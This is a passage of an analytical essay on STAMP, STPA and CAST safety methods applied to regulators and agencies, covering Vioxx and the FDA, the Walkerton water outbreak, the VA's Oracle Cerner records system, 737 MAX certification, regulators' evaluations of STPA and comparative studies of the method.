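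Formally, the reporting lines of the centres and the programmes still join only at the top, much as Griffin intended, and NASA says that the combined post will protect autonomy in critical engineering decisions. But the chief engineer now also manages the centre directors, who are responsible for budgets, staff and projects. In 2005 the Inspector General worried that centre directors would have to keep two jobs separate, and the same concern now applies to the chief engineer.

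## Public regulators and agencies: drug approval, drinking water and hospital records

NASA could have closed most of the gaps in its safety authority by rewriting its own plan. Public regulators seldom have that much control. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not make or prescribe drugs, and Ontario's environment ministry did not run the wells in the town of Walkerton. Both worked through companies, utilities, laboratories and doctors with their own interests, and relied on them for much of their information.

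### Vioxx and the control of drug safety

Merck began selling Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, in the United States in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *A case study of Vioxx using STAMP* (Couturier, 2010) estimates 27,000 deaths from the drug in the United States, while *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet?* (Scudellari) puts the number as high as 55,000.

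Couturier's study was a master's thesis at MIT, supervised by Leveson. In 2012 Leveson, Couturier and colleagues, including some from medicine, presented the analysis in *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*. They wanted to know which flaws in the system had let the harm happen and whether the reforms that followed would prevent a repeat.

Leveson and colleagues started with two losses: patients get a treatment that harms them, or patients do not get a treatment they need. The second loss makes drug regulation different from most safety engineering. Missile designers can usually treat doing nothing as safe because an unlaunched missile harms no one, but the FDA can't, because refusing or withdrawing a drug can also lead to deaths. Leveson and colleagues therefore took "safe" to mean an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. They listed needless delay in approving a good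 drug as a hazard, along with a misleading label on a bad one.

At the top of the control structure, Congress sets the FDA's budget and powers. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug and what the label must say at approval. Doctors decide who gets the drug and insurers decide whether to pay for it. Feedback should travel the other way, with patients telling doctors about side effects, doctors and companies reporting them to the FDA, and researchers publishing trials in journals that doctors read.

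The FDA contains two controllers. Its Office of New Drugs reviews applications, and its Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology monitors drugs already on sale. Drug companies' fees paid for a significant part of the Office of New Drugs' work, but when Vioxx came on the market, the fees could not pay for the surveillance office's work. The surveillance office could advise the Office of New Drugs but could not overrule it. The FDA also could not change a label without the manufacturer's agreement.

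The team looked for missing controls with a *gap analysis*. They traced safety goals to controllers, as in the NASA study, and also asked whether each controller could do its job. The tracing had found unassigned duties at NASA, but it found none here. The FDA, the companies and the doctors all had a duty to watch for harmful side effects. This overlap works well if they share what they see, but badly if each assumes that another is watching.

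The other weak controls also existed on paper. The law required companies to report every adverse event they knew of, which gave them a reason not to run studies that might reveal one. Doctors had to keep up with the evidence, but they had little time to read original trials, and much of what they heard came from sales staff. After one of Merck's own trials found more heart attacks among Vioxx users, the company gave its sales staff a card to show doctors, and the card omitted the finding. A careful doctor who relied on it had a wrong process model and would have prescribed the drug in good faith.

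Leveson and colleagues used system dynamics to explain why these weaknesses lasted. More prescriptions bring in more money, which pays for more marketing, which leads to more prescriptions. A balancing loop should counter this reinforcing loop, as more prescriptions produce more reports of side effects and doctors become more cautious. With Vioxx, the balancing loop was too slow. Doctors had written millions of prescriptions before anyone acknowledged the first severe side effects, and researchers took a long time to publish data on them. The FDA's database of adverse events was so poor that FDA scientists used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large private healthcare provider, to establish the link between Vioxx and heart disease.

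### Testing the reforms of 2007

Congress responded with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which took most of its safety measures from the 25 recommendations in a report by the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body. Leveson and colleagues added the new powers and duties to their models one controller at a time, then joined the models to trace the effects through the whole system. Finally, they checked the list of safety requirements for any that the reformed structure still could not enforce.

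| Change in 2007 | Benefit the authors expected | What might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Better information systems for side effects | Earlier warnings, which strengthen the balancing loop | Some side effects take years to appear |
| Power to change labels and require more studies | The FDA can act without the company's consent | The surveillance office still only advises |
| Company fees help pay for surveillance | More staff and more studies | The surveillance office now also depends on the industry's money |
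| More reports, advertisements and risk plans to review | Closer oversight | The FDA may lack the staff, so each task gets less attention |
| Fewer conflict-of-interest waivers for outside advisers | Less biased advice | Many of the best-qualified experts have ties to industry |

They concluded that most of the changes would work as intended, and admitted that this was "not very surprising". Their findings about side effects are more interesting. For example, they argued that a stricter rule for advisers would leave the FDA short of qualified people unless the agency also made serving on a committee more rewarding.

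In their view, several gaps remained. The surveillance office was still not independent of the office that had approved the drugs. Congress had not given the FDA's commissioner a fixed six-year term, so the agency's leadership would keep changing often, and it had not funded surveillance from general taxation. The Institute of Medicine had already recommended both measures, so the modelling's contribution was to explain why they mattered.

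Neither the Act nor the Institute's report mentioned two other issues: the need for studies that compare a new drug with existing treatments, and how certain the FDA should be of harm before a recall. The second may be the hardest question in the case, since waiting for proof leaves dangerous drugs on sale and acting on suspicion removes useful ones. The analysis raises this question but does not answer it. Leveson and colleagues also objected that nearly all the reforms applied to the FDA, although doctors, journals and companies had contributed to the failure too.

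Experts from the FDA, the drug industry, medicine and universities reviewed the models behind these predictions, individually and in two group sessions. But much of the data needed to test the models belonged to companies or remained secret because of the Vioxx lawsuits, and some did not exist. The team therefore used the models only qualitatively, following the arrows to see which pressures would rise or fall. This works when all the effects on an outcome go in the same direction. But company fees for surveillance pay for more staff and also make the agency more dependent on industry, and without numbers the team could not tell which effect is larger. Leveson and colleagues say only that the new pressure could "potentially offset" the benefit.

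By 2012 the Act was five years old, yet the paper mostly describes the Act's effects in the future tense. Some of its predictions could already have been tested, for example by comparing how quickly the FDA changed labels before and after 2007. Congress renewed the system of company fees in 2012, 2017 and 2022.

### Walkerton's test results

A real case in Ontario closely resembles the invented one, in which an inspectorate never saw its contractor's test results. In May 2000 heavy rain washed cattle manure into a shallow well that supplied Walkerton, a town of about 4,800 people. The water had too little chlorine to kill the bacteria. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. Leveson analysed the outbreak in her 2004 paper on socio-technical risk and again in her 2011 book, taking her facts mainly from the public inquiry led by the judge Dennis O'Connor.

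Until 1996, provincial laboratories tested the water. When they found contamination, they told the utility and also alerted the environment ministry and local health officials. The government then ended this service as part of its budget cuts and left towns to hire private laboratories. Private laboratories could test water just as well, but the provincial ones had also been a feedback path to the regulators. Ontario had only a guideline, not a law, to make private laboratories replace it.

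The gap did not show at first, because Walkerton's first private laboratory kept alerting the ministry anyway. Shortly before the outbreak, the utility switched to a laboratory that treated results as confidential to the client. On 17 May the new laboratory reported contamination only to the utility, whose manager hid this from the health officials who asked him about the water. The officials worked out from the pattern of illness that something was wrong and told residents on 21 May to boil their water.

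Other controls had been weakening too. The ministry had lost much of its budget and staff, and it preferred voluntary compliance to legal orders, an approach that is sensible when operators are honest. Its inspectors had not noticed that the utility's staff were falsifying chlorine readings in their logs. The utility's staff did not think they were endangering anyone. They drank the untreated water themselves, and residents complained when the tap water tasted of chlorine.

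In Leveson's account, each control had compensated for weaknesses in another. A vulnerable well is tolerable while the chlorination works, and inspectors or an outside laboratory may catch careless chlorination. The people who cut the laboratory service, reduced inspections or changed contractors each saw one part of the system. None of their decisions caused an outbreak at the time, so they had no sign of how little protection was left.

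The inquiry also examined how much difference each control would have made, which a control structure cannot show. O'Connor concluded that if the laboratory had notified the authorities, the warning would have come about two days earlier and hundreds fewer people would have fallen ill. He found that automatic chlorine and turbidity monitors on the well would have prevented the outbreak. The control structure shows both gaps as missing feedback, and an analyst with no other information might well have recommended a laboratory notification rule first because it was cheaper.

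Ontario made notification compulsory in August 2000, before Leveson's analyses appeared. Officials had known about the problem since at least 1997, when the province's health minister wrote to the environment minister to ask for a legal guarantee that the authorities would learn of bad results. The environment minister declined to propose one. Officials could therefore see the gap in advance without STAMP, but the health minister lacked the power to close it.

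### The veterans' hospital records

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a health service with more than nine million enrolled patients. For decades its hospitals used VistA, a record system its own staff had built and local facilities had adapted into about 130 versions. In 2018 the VA bought a commercial system from Cerner, which Oracle acquired in 2022. The first site switched in 2020, and the VA paused the rollout in 2023 after reaching five sites. The Spokesman-Review reports that the department has linked the new system to more than 4,400 cases of harm, including six deaths, and that most of the cases occurred before the pause.

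Leveson and Powell (2025), in *Challenges in Deploying the Oracle Cerner EHR and Potential Paths Forward*, used CAST to find out why. One of their clearest findings is a broken control loop in the software. When the system could not deliver a doctor's order, such as a blood test or referral, it put the order in an "unknown queue" without telling the doctor. Doctors, hearing nothing, reasonably assumed the order had arrived. At the first sites in Washington State, about 11,000 orders went undelivered, and the VA's inspector general estimated that 149 veterans came to harm.

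A user had described the problem in an online help forum in 2014. The VA filed its first complaint about lost orders in October 2020, and Cerner added an alert for doctors in February 2022. Meanwhile the hospitals hired extra staff to search the queue by hand. Leveson and Powell note that the company called the queue a feature. They accept that storing undeliverable orders is reasonable, but object to the missing feedback.

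Another defect made some results hard to find. About 79,000 of the system's 200,000 codes for clinical events had no place in its hierarchy of categories, so doctors could miss the information filed under them. The configuration came from a hospital group in Utah, which had tried it in 2011, found it inadequate and produced a better version in 2014. Cerner used the 2011 version for the Defense Department and then offered it to the VA, which accepted it.

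Leveson and Powell traced these technical faults back to decisions about who would run the programme:

- The VA moved control of the project from its health administration, which had the experts on medical records and the patient safety offices, to departmental headquarters. None of the headquarters groups in charge had patient safety among its official responsibilities.
- It skipped competitive bidding because it assumed that a system which suited the Defense Department would suit veterans' hospitals. Veterans are older on average and need a wider range of care.
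- It asked councils and working groups with more than a thousand members to help configure a product with over 5,000 settings, but gave no one person both the authority and the expertise to decide.
- It left safety largely to the supplier. Leveson and Powell could find no hazard analysis of the system in use at the VA.

Agencies that buy software are likely to rely on the supplier in the same way. Hospitals know their own work but depend on the supplier to understand the program, and the supplier does not know every hospital that will use it. Leveson and Powell argue that the buyer has to keep responsibility for safety, because a product's safety depends on where and how people use it.

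They said the VA could fix the known problems and then continue, work with a company on a new commercial system, or commission one for the VA alone. They wanted the VA to establish its own requirements first, whichever option it chose. They warned that a wider rollout without the fixes would very likely repeat the problems on a larger scale.

The study has some serious limits, most of which it acknowledges. The researchers had two months and could not interview staff at the hospitals where the system had gone live. For those hospitals they relied heavily on the inspector general's reports, so much of their evidence of harm was already public. The study also puts the estimated cost at about $50 billion over the next ten years, whereas the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee heard a figure of $50.8 billion over 28 years.

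There appears to be no official reply to Leveson and Powell. The VA sped up its rollout instead of pausing as they advised. In December 2025, Oracle's Verma (2025) told a House subcommittee that 13 sites would switch in 2026, 26 in 2027, and the last by 2031. Healthcare Dive reported that legislators and a government auditor at the hearing worried about several hospitals switching at once, and that Verma said Oracle had a plan and enough staff for each hospital.

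The VA has also been slow to act on official advice. By December 2025, it had not fully implemented 16 of the 18 recommendations that GAO, Congress's audit office, had made about the programme. The VA did tighten the supplier's contract in May 2023, after severe problems with how the company handled major system failures. VA OIG, the department's inspector general, traced those problems to the original 2018 contract and thought the new terms could go further. The MIT report cannot have prompted the new terms, because it came out almost two years later.

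### Hindsight

An investigator who already knows that Vioxx caused heart attacks can follow the few arrows on the map that lead to heart attacks, while the FDA had to watch every arrow. Scientific American's *Avoiding Another Vioxx* quotes an FDA official, Sandra Kweder, who said that conflicting studies had left the agency and its advisers "stumped". In hindsight, the trial that showed the danger stands out, and it is easy to see whatever kept people from acting on it as a defect.

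The choice of cases makes this worse, because Leveson and her colleagues analysed a drug that the system had failed to control and did not draw the same map for one that it had handled well. Such a map would have shown the same company fees and overlapping duties. In 2005, two years before the reforms, Pfizer withdrew a related painkiller, Bextra, on the FDA's recommendation. The Vioxx scandal had made everyone more alert by then, but the case shows that an agency with all these gaps could still act. To know whether a gap causes failures, one would have to compare how often regulators fail with it and without it.

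CAST offers some protection against hindsight bias because the analyst must judge each decision only by what people knew at the time, but this is hard to do without talking to them. Leveson and Powell say Cerner believed its product was "so intuitive" that users needed little training, yet they also say they know nothing about the makeup of the teams that designed it. When an analyst infers a belief from a bad outcome, the analyst is guessing at the process model, and hindsight can bias that guess.

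Testing proposed reforms is a better answer to the objection. Nobody knew in advance whether company fees would weaken the FDA's surveillance, so that prediction could not have come from knowing how the Vioxx case ended. But the models came from a single failure and may give too much weight to whatever went wrong in it. A forecast also has to be specific enough to turn out wrong, and someone has to check it. The 2026 sites are the first large test of the warning about the VA, but the warning applies only if the department has not fixed the problems. GAO counted more than 1,500 changes to the system by June 2024 and about 1,800 requests still open in February 2025. If the new sites do well, the VA, Leveson and Powell can all say that the department fixed enough, so good results would not show that the warning was wrong.

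Some newer studies did not start from a particular accident. The FDA paid for Synensys and MIT's *FDA System Safety within Laboratory Data Exchanges End of Base Year Report* (2023), an STPA of how medical test results move between US laboratories, hospitals and agencies. According to MIT's summary, the researchers interviewed fifty people, identified hundreds of unsafe control actions and causal scenarios, and made twelve recommendations, including that someone take responsibility for the gaps between agencies. The report carries a notice that its views are not the FDA's. There is no sign so far that the agency has changed a rule because of it.

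Not everyone in the field accepted its findings. At a January 2024 meeting of SHIELD (2024), a group that works on laboratory data standards, one participant argued that the bodies that write the standards already had well-established feedback loops and that the real problem was getting laboratories to adopt the standards. An FDA participant replied that the interviewees had said they lacked feedback. Both may be right if feedback channels exist but the people who need them do not know about them or find them useless. An analyst working only from documents would have recorded the channels as present and missed the interviewees' complaint.

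The VA's health administration also partly funded *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology* (Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), a plan for managing the safety of medical software. In a related STPA, Thomas, Kim and colleagues examined the VA's software for suggesting diagnoses and warning doctors about prescriptions (*System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, 2025). Among other weaknesses, they found that feedback went unused and that nobody was clearly responsible for the software's clinical rules. *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as finding major weaknesses before a loss, but the VA's record system had already harmed patients by then, so the team had some idea where to look.

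The drug company Roche came closer to starting from scratch when it applied STPA to its own *signal management*, the process of working out whether a drug is causing a reported side effect. *Assessing the value of system theoretic process analysis in a pharmacovigilance process* concludes that the method is powerful but so laborious that it best suits high-risk processes. European drug safety rules tell companies to monitor how well their own monitoring works, and the project's slides, *System Theoretic Process Analysis*, give this as the reason for doing a formal risk analysis at all.

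## Aviation certification and the regulators' evaluation of STPA

Aviation regulators have examined STPA more closely than any of the agencies described so far. About twenty experts from five aviation bodies learned the method, tried it on aircraft systems that had already passed certification, and recommended that their organisations use it. They also asked whether it would have caught the flaws in the Boeing 737 MAX, which passed certification in 2017 and crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019.

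### Who checks what

In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design meets the regulations. The manufacturer and its suppliers carry out the safety assessment, and the FAA reviews and accepts it. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how this worked for the 737 MAX. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, which took part in the inquiries into both 737 MAX crashes.

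The engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each function of the aircraft could go wrong and grade the effect of each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines how much protection the equipment, crew procedures and training have to provide. The engineers then use fault trees and similar methods to show that the design provides that protection. Most follow two guidelines from SAE International, an engineering standards body. ARP4754 covers development. ARP4761 covers safety assessment, and its latest version is *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023).

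The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf, and it oversees their work. It delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the 737 MAX, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned that review from experts at its own offices, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The experts did not object to delegation itself, since most aviation authorities use it.

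Assumptions about pilots affect all of this work because the severity grade of a fault depends on how the crew responds. A fault that a pilot corrects within seconds may only add to the workload, but the same fault can destroy the aircraft if the pilot does not recognise it. The FAA's flight test guide let manufacturers assume that a pilot would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls. An assumption like this passes from the guidance into the manufacturer's assessment, which the FAA then accepts, but the crew who are expected to respond that way may never be told about it.

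### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail. It acted when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a faulty reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS.

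Boeing graded unintended MCAS action as "major", two grades below catastrophic. To test how pilots would respond, its engineers moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers didn't simulate the sensor fault that might cause this movement. A faulty sensor would also make the captain's column shake to warn of a stall, and would set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

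This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They found the switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. In March 2019 a sensor fault set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

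The official reviews also describe what others in the control structure did not know:

| Controller | What it had to decide | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's safety assessors | How serious an MCAS fault would be | How a crew would react to several alerts at once |
| The FAA office overseeing Boeing | Whether Boeing's work on MCAS was adequate | Enough about MCAS to judge independently |
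| The FAA board for pilot training | What pilots needed to learn | The full role of MCAS, because the draft crew manual no longer described it |
| The pilots | Which emergency procedure to follow | Which of the many alerts mattered most |

Boeing also changed MCAS during certification, extending it from high-speed turns to low speeds and making it much more aggressive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some certification documents did not reflect the change and that nobody had adequately reviewed the assumptions behind them. The review recommended that the FAA consider adding feedback paths to the certification process. It also reported that the FAA's oversight office had too few specialists, and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA.

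The official reviewers used documents and briefings to find these gaps, which are the kind CAST is meant to find. So a STAMP analysis of the 737 MAX is worth doing only if it adds something else.

In the MIT thesis *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (2024), Lopes Rose tried to explain why the standard assessment methods had missed the faulty assumptions. He applied CAST to both accidents and then STPA to the systems involved. In slides with the same title, Rose (2024) argues that most of the official analyses identified the assumptions but did not systematically question the methods. This is a little unfair to the NTSB, which asked the FAA to develop better tools for testing assumptions about pilots and pointed out that the FAA and industry had called the existing ones unsatisfactory in a joint 2002 study. But Rose is more specific than the NTSB about what the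 methods lack.

His best example is the unwritten assumption that a faulty MCAS would move the stabiliser continuously. Boeing's documents stated that a crew would recognise continuous unintended nose-down movement of the stabiliser as a runaway and follow the checklist for it. But MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds at a time. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, after which MCAS waited five seconds and started again. The checklist described a runaway as continuous, so even a calm crew could have decided that it did not apply.

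According to Rose, engineers doing a traditional assessment list the assumptions they have some doubt about, which leaves out any they haven't noticed. STPA requires the analyst to ask why a pilot might not cut the power to the stabiliser, and one plausible answer is that its movement keeps stopping. The FAA had already warned crews about repeated nose-down movements in an emergency directive after the first crash, but Rose showed where in the assessment this behaviour could have come up.

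Rose identified three other weaknesses in the standards:

- They treat people separately from the machine. One passage he quotes assumes that crews follow documented procedures, which is the very thing the assessment of MCAS needed to test.
- They give little guidance on accidents without a failure. A fault tree needs probabilities, and nobody has a meaningful figure for the chance that a crew and a program will misunderstand each other.
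- They handle circular causes badly. The pilots' correction of MCAS was followed by another MCAS command, which they had to correct again.

He concluded that STPA could help with all four. ICAO is less sure about the last. In its guidance, it lists a failure to address "dynamic, non-linear behaviours" among the method's limitations, although it says elsewhere that STPA can model them. An analyst can use STPA to describe the loop between MCAS and the pilots as a scenario, but needs a simulator or a model to work out how quickly the crew would lose control.

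Rose also had hindsight, as the Vioxx analysts did. An STPA during development would have needed an accurate description of MCAS, and someone would have had to repeat the analysis when Boeing extended the system to low speeds. If its analysts had received the same outdated documents as everyone else, they would have analysed the earlier, milder version of MCAS.

A related study avoids part of this problem by examining an invented accident. The Sikorsky S-92A helicopter flies mainly to offshore platforms under FAA exemptions, because it does not meet the certification rules for landing on raised decks. According to MIT's summary, Veras Neto, Rose and Thomas (2025) applied CAST to an S-92A accident scenario based closely on a real incident, and found unsafe decisions by crews, operators, the manufacturer and the FAA.

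### The regulators try the method

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports the results of a broader test sponsored by the FAA. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors, so both had a stake in the outcome. The participants came from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, ICAO and NASA. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

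They first agreed on the questions an evaluation should answer. After training, they applied STPA to real systems that had already passed the standard assessment. They learned what had gone wrong with those systems in service only after doing the analysis.

The main published example is software that protects an aircraft from an engine stuck at high thrust. If this happens while the pilots are abandoning a takeoff, the aircraft may run off the runway, so the software shuts the engine down. The same command is dangerous in flight, particularly if it reaches both engines. The slides by vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, show how an analyst works backwards from an in-flight shutdown to its possible causes. The software would shut down an engine in flight if it wrongly determined that the aircraft was on the ground and the engine was stuck. The analyst then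 looks for readings that could lead to these errors, including when nothing has broken.

The slides list three design flaws that could shut down both engines:

1. Two failures could combine in a way that engineers would not expect.
2. A single failure could affect several software systems at once.
3. Three systems could interact, with no failure at all, if a pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

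Such shutdowns had already happened. In 2016, the protection software caused both engines to flame out on an aircraft that had been certified without STPA. The only result was a delay. It happened again in 2018. The aircraft landed safely but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff found no failed component. vanHoudt and Thomas report that the flaws behind both events exactly matched those STPA found. The design in the 2018 case also broke an existing regulation, so the rule was adequate but the assessment had missed the breach.

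This example's history makes it stronger evidence than the 737 MAX. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, Rolls-Royce had published an STPA of a similar system in 2014, two years before the first event. That system had already gone through the standard assessment and two years of flight tests. The STPA found a single failure with catastrophic effects and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the engineers had to make several late design changes. The systems that later shut down engines were on other aircraft, but they had the same purpose and turned out to have the same flaws.

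The participants did not know about the shutdowns, so hindsight cannot explain their original finding, but it may explain why this example was chosen. The standard process had already failed on this type of system, which gave STPA something to find, so the result does not show how STPA would perform on a system picked at random. Thomas and Van Houdt also do not say how many of the participants' other scenarios turned out to be false alarms, and they do not name the aircraft, which would let outsiders check the match.

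The survey at the end was very favourable:

| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would STPA catch the 737 MAX issues more reliably than current practice? | 69% | 6% | 25% |
| Should STPA be part of safety assessment? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Will it be? | 75% | 12% | 13% |

These percentages are consistent with 16 respondents, in which case 6% is one person. The discussion of the 737 MAX ran over time and some participants missed part of it, which may explain why a quarter did not answer that question. All the respondents agreed that STPA produces important insights that current processes miss. They had just completed a course given by the method's advocates, but their opinions are still useful because they knew the existing process well and had reason to defend it.

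FAA staff who took earlier classes were also positive, but some were unsure how a regulator would use the method. One participant commented, "Not sure how an oversight org would use directly." Thomas and Van Houdt answer that a regulator can use STPA to decide what to ask a manufacturer, even if the manufacturer has not used it.

The participants' recommendations ranged from more staff training to making STPA results mandatory. The intermediate options were trial projects, in which a manufacturer would formally use the method and discuss the results with the authorities, and written guidance that would accept STPA as one way to demonstrate safety. The report carries a notice that none of this is FAA policy, and nobody asked the agencies for an official position. The participants did not try STPA on a complete certification project.

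### Permitted, but not required

No civil aviation regulator appears to require STPA. The FAA permits it in principle, because its guidance on safety assessment is not mandatory and a manufacturer may propose another way to show compliance. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer proposed STPA as an alternative to the usual aviation security standards and had the proposal accepted. That proposal concerned cybersecurity, however, and in 2024 the FAA still had no guidance for manufacturers that wanted to base a safety assessment on STPA.

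ICAO's guidance of January 2024 does not require the use of STPA either. A panel of safety management experts wrote it to help others choose between methods, and it presents STPA as a complement to the safety management systems that ICAO's standards already describe. It advises very small organisations to pool resources and do the analysis jointly, partly because contractors often run many of these organisations' important processes.

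Engineering standards have developed further:

- In 2022 SAE published a recommended practice for STPA. It now applies to any industry, as the title of the revised version shows: SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023).
- SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), also called J3307, defines the terms, the steps and the documents that an analyst has to produce. A company may use it to help meet contractual or regulatory requirements.
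- A separate SAE document, AIR6913, explains how to use STPA with the two civil aircraft guidelines. Thomas (2025), in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance*, quotes its description of the method as a "supplemental lens".

The last phrase fits civil aviation today, where a manufacturer that uses STPA adds it to the established assessment and still has to do the fault trees. In defence, by contrast, a contract can make STPA mandatory, and J3307 gives the example of a government contract that does. Such a requirement comes from the customer and binds only the company that signed the contract.

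The standards make it easier for a regulator to accept STPA, because a reviewer can check whether an analysis has all the required parts. A complete analysis can still be wrong, for example if the engineer drew the control structure incorrectly.

In July 2026 ASTM International, another standards body, updated its *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems*. Companies can use the analyses in it to prepare for technical discussions with the certifying authority. The guide covers autonomous systems in general, so it is not evidence that regulators have accepted STPA. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to learn about a manufacturer's assumptions in early discussions of this kind.

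### What adoption depended on

STPA got this far in aviation partly because a regulator could already refuse to certify an aircraft. Manufacturers have to produce a safety assessment anyway, and a government employee has to read it, so advocates of STPA only had to change how people did an existing task. They could also attach the method to an existing pair of guidelines, so each company did not have to negotiate its own version with the regulator.

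Trained people are harder to supply. Thomas and Van Houdt write that an STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator, and that becoming one usually takes years of leading large projects, not just reading papers and attending workshops. The FAA needed a few facilitators of its own and reviewers who could recognise a poor analysis. Suppliers and auditors needed the same skills. The defence company L3Harris found that STPA identified relevant hazards six times faster than its usual techniques, but struggled to train staff without expert instructors. Its managers were also reluctant to change without government rules or guidance on the method.

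STPA analysts also need detailed design information. One participant in the FAA project found it difficult, if not impossible, to describe how a subsystem behaves without a representative diagram of it. Manufacturers have this information and regulators see what manufacturers submit, but outside researchers usually see none of it. On the 737 MAX, even the FAA did not know enough about MCAS, and training its staff in STPA would not have supplied that information.

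The participants thought that manufacturers had little reason to volunteer such facts. If a company uses a new method and finds a hazard that the standard process would have missed, telling the regulator may delay certification and invite questions that its competitors do not face. Regulators who waited for manufacturers to submit STPA results would therefore gain little experience with the method, and they need that experience to write the guidance that manufacturers are waiting for.

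The proposed trial projects were meant to break this deadlock. FAA staff recommended that the agency choose a real application and analyse it with a joint team from the FAA and industry, led by a qualified facilitator. The results would inform decisions about rules and policy. The FAA does not appear to have published the results of such a trial.

One military aviation authority did act on an analysis of its own procedures. In 2020, a Brazilian Air Force team reported on an STPA of how the country certifies military aircraft, from design approval to continued airworthiness. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the analysis found gaps in the process and led to improvements at the certification authority. They do not say what the improvements were, and there is no evidence yet about their effect on safety.

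## Tests of STPA against other methods, and what it costs

The regulators in the FAA evaluation compared their findings with assessments that manufacturers had finished years earlier. In a stricter test, two teams analyze the same system without being told what is wrong with it, one using STPA and the other an older method. Such tests are rare, and the existing ones concern machines and software, not institutions.

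### Two teams, one system

In 2022, Jamal, Arif and colleagues published a comparison of STPA with the usual method in the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants. Engineers there usually carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a design asking what would happen if, say, a flow or pressure were higher or lower than intended. According to MIT's summary, independent expert teams applied HAZOP and STPA to a real system whose flaws had already led to a hazardous and costly incident that neither team knew about. The STPA team made critical recommendations that would have prevented the incident, and the HAZOP team missed them.

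This design guards against hindsight better than any of the governance studies, because the teams could not see the answers their findings would be checked against. But like the FAA's engine example, it covers a single system with a history of problems, so it does not show how often either team would raise false alarms.

As nuclear plants replaced older controls with digital ones, engineers had to analyse software with tools meant for hardware. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, therefore compared five methods for analysing digital controls. Idaho National Laboratory lists them as failure mode analysis, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and the less common purpose graph analysis. EPRI concluded that no method in its current form could deal with all the hazards of digital systems, and suggested combining two established methods instead of inventing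 another. It then worked with Sandia National Laboratories to develop HAZCADS, a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees.

STPA did well, since it was one of the two methods chosen. But the result supports a more modest claim than Leveson's position that the chain-of-events model is just a subset of her own, because an engineer who follows EPRI's advice still draws fault trees.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held six seminars and four workshops to find out whether its staff could learn to review an STPA that a power company might submit. Thomas helped to run the project, which ended in 2021. According to MIT, the staff found real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. They considered STPA a suitable complement to the commission's existing work, which is close to what the aviation regulators concluded.

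### The student experiment

The most fully reported comparison used beginners. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups looked for software safety requirements in three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group applied fault trees, failure mode analysis and STPA to a different system each, so that nobody could reuse what they had learned about a system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. Each group then merged its members' results into one list per method, which gave three lists for each method and nine in total.

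| Average of three lists | Fault trees | Failure mode analysis | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of types of requirement found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in effectiveness and the extra time STPA took were both statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

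The 44% is easy to misread, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no master list of correct answers. They calculated each method's share, which they call recall, as

requirements found with that method / requirements found with all three methods.

The three averages (0.231, 0.326 and 0.443) add up to exactly 1. They would add up to more than 1 if two groups had found the same requirement and the total had included it only once. So either no two methods ever led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe of three analyses of the same train door, or the total included duplicates separately. If it did, the averages only compare the lengths of the lists and don't show what share of the real dangers any group found.

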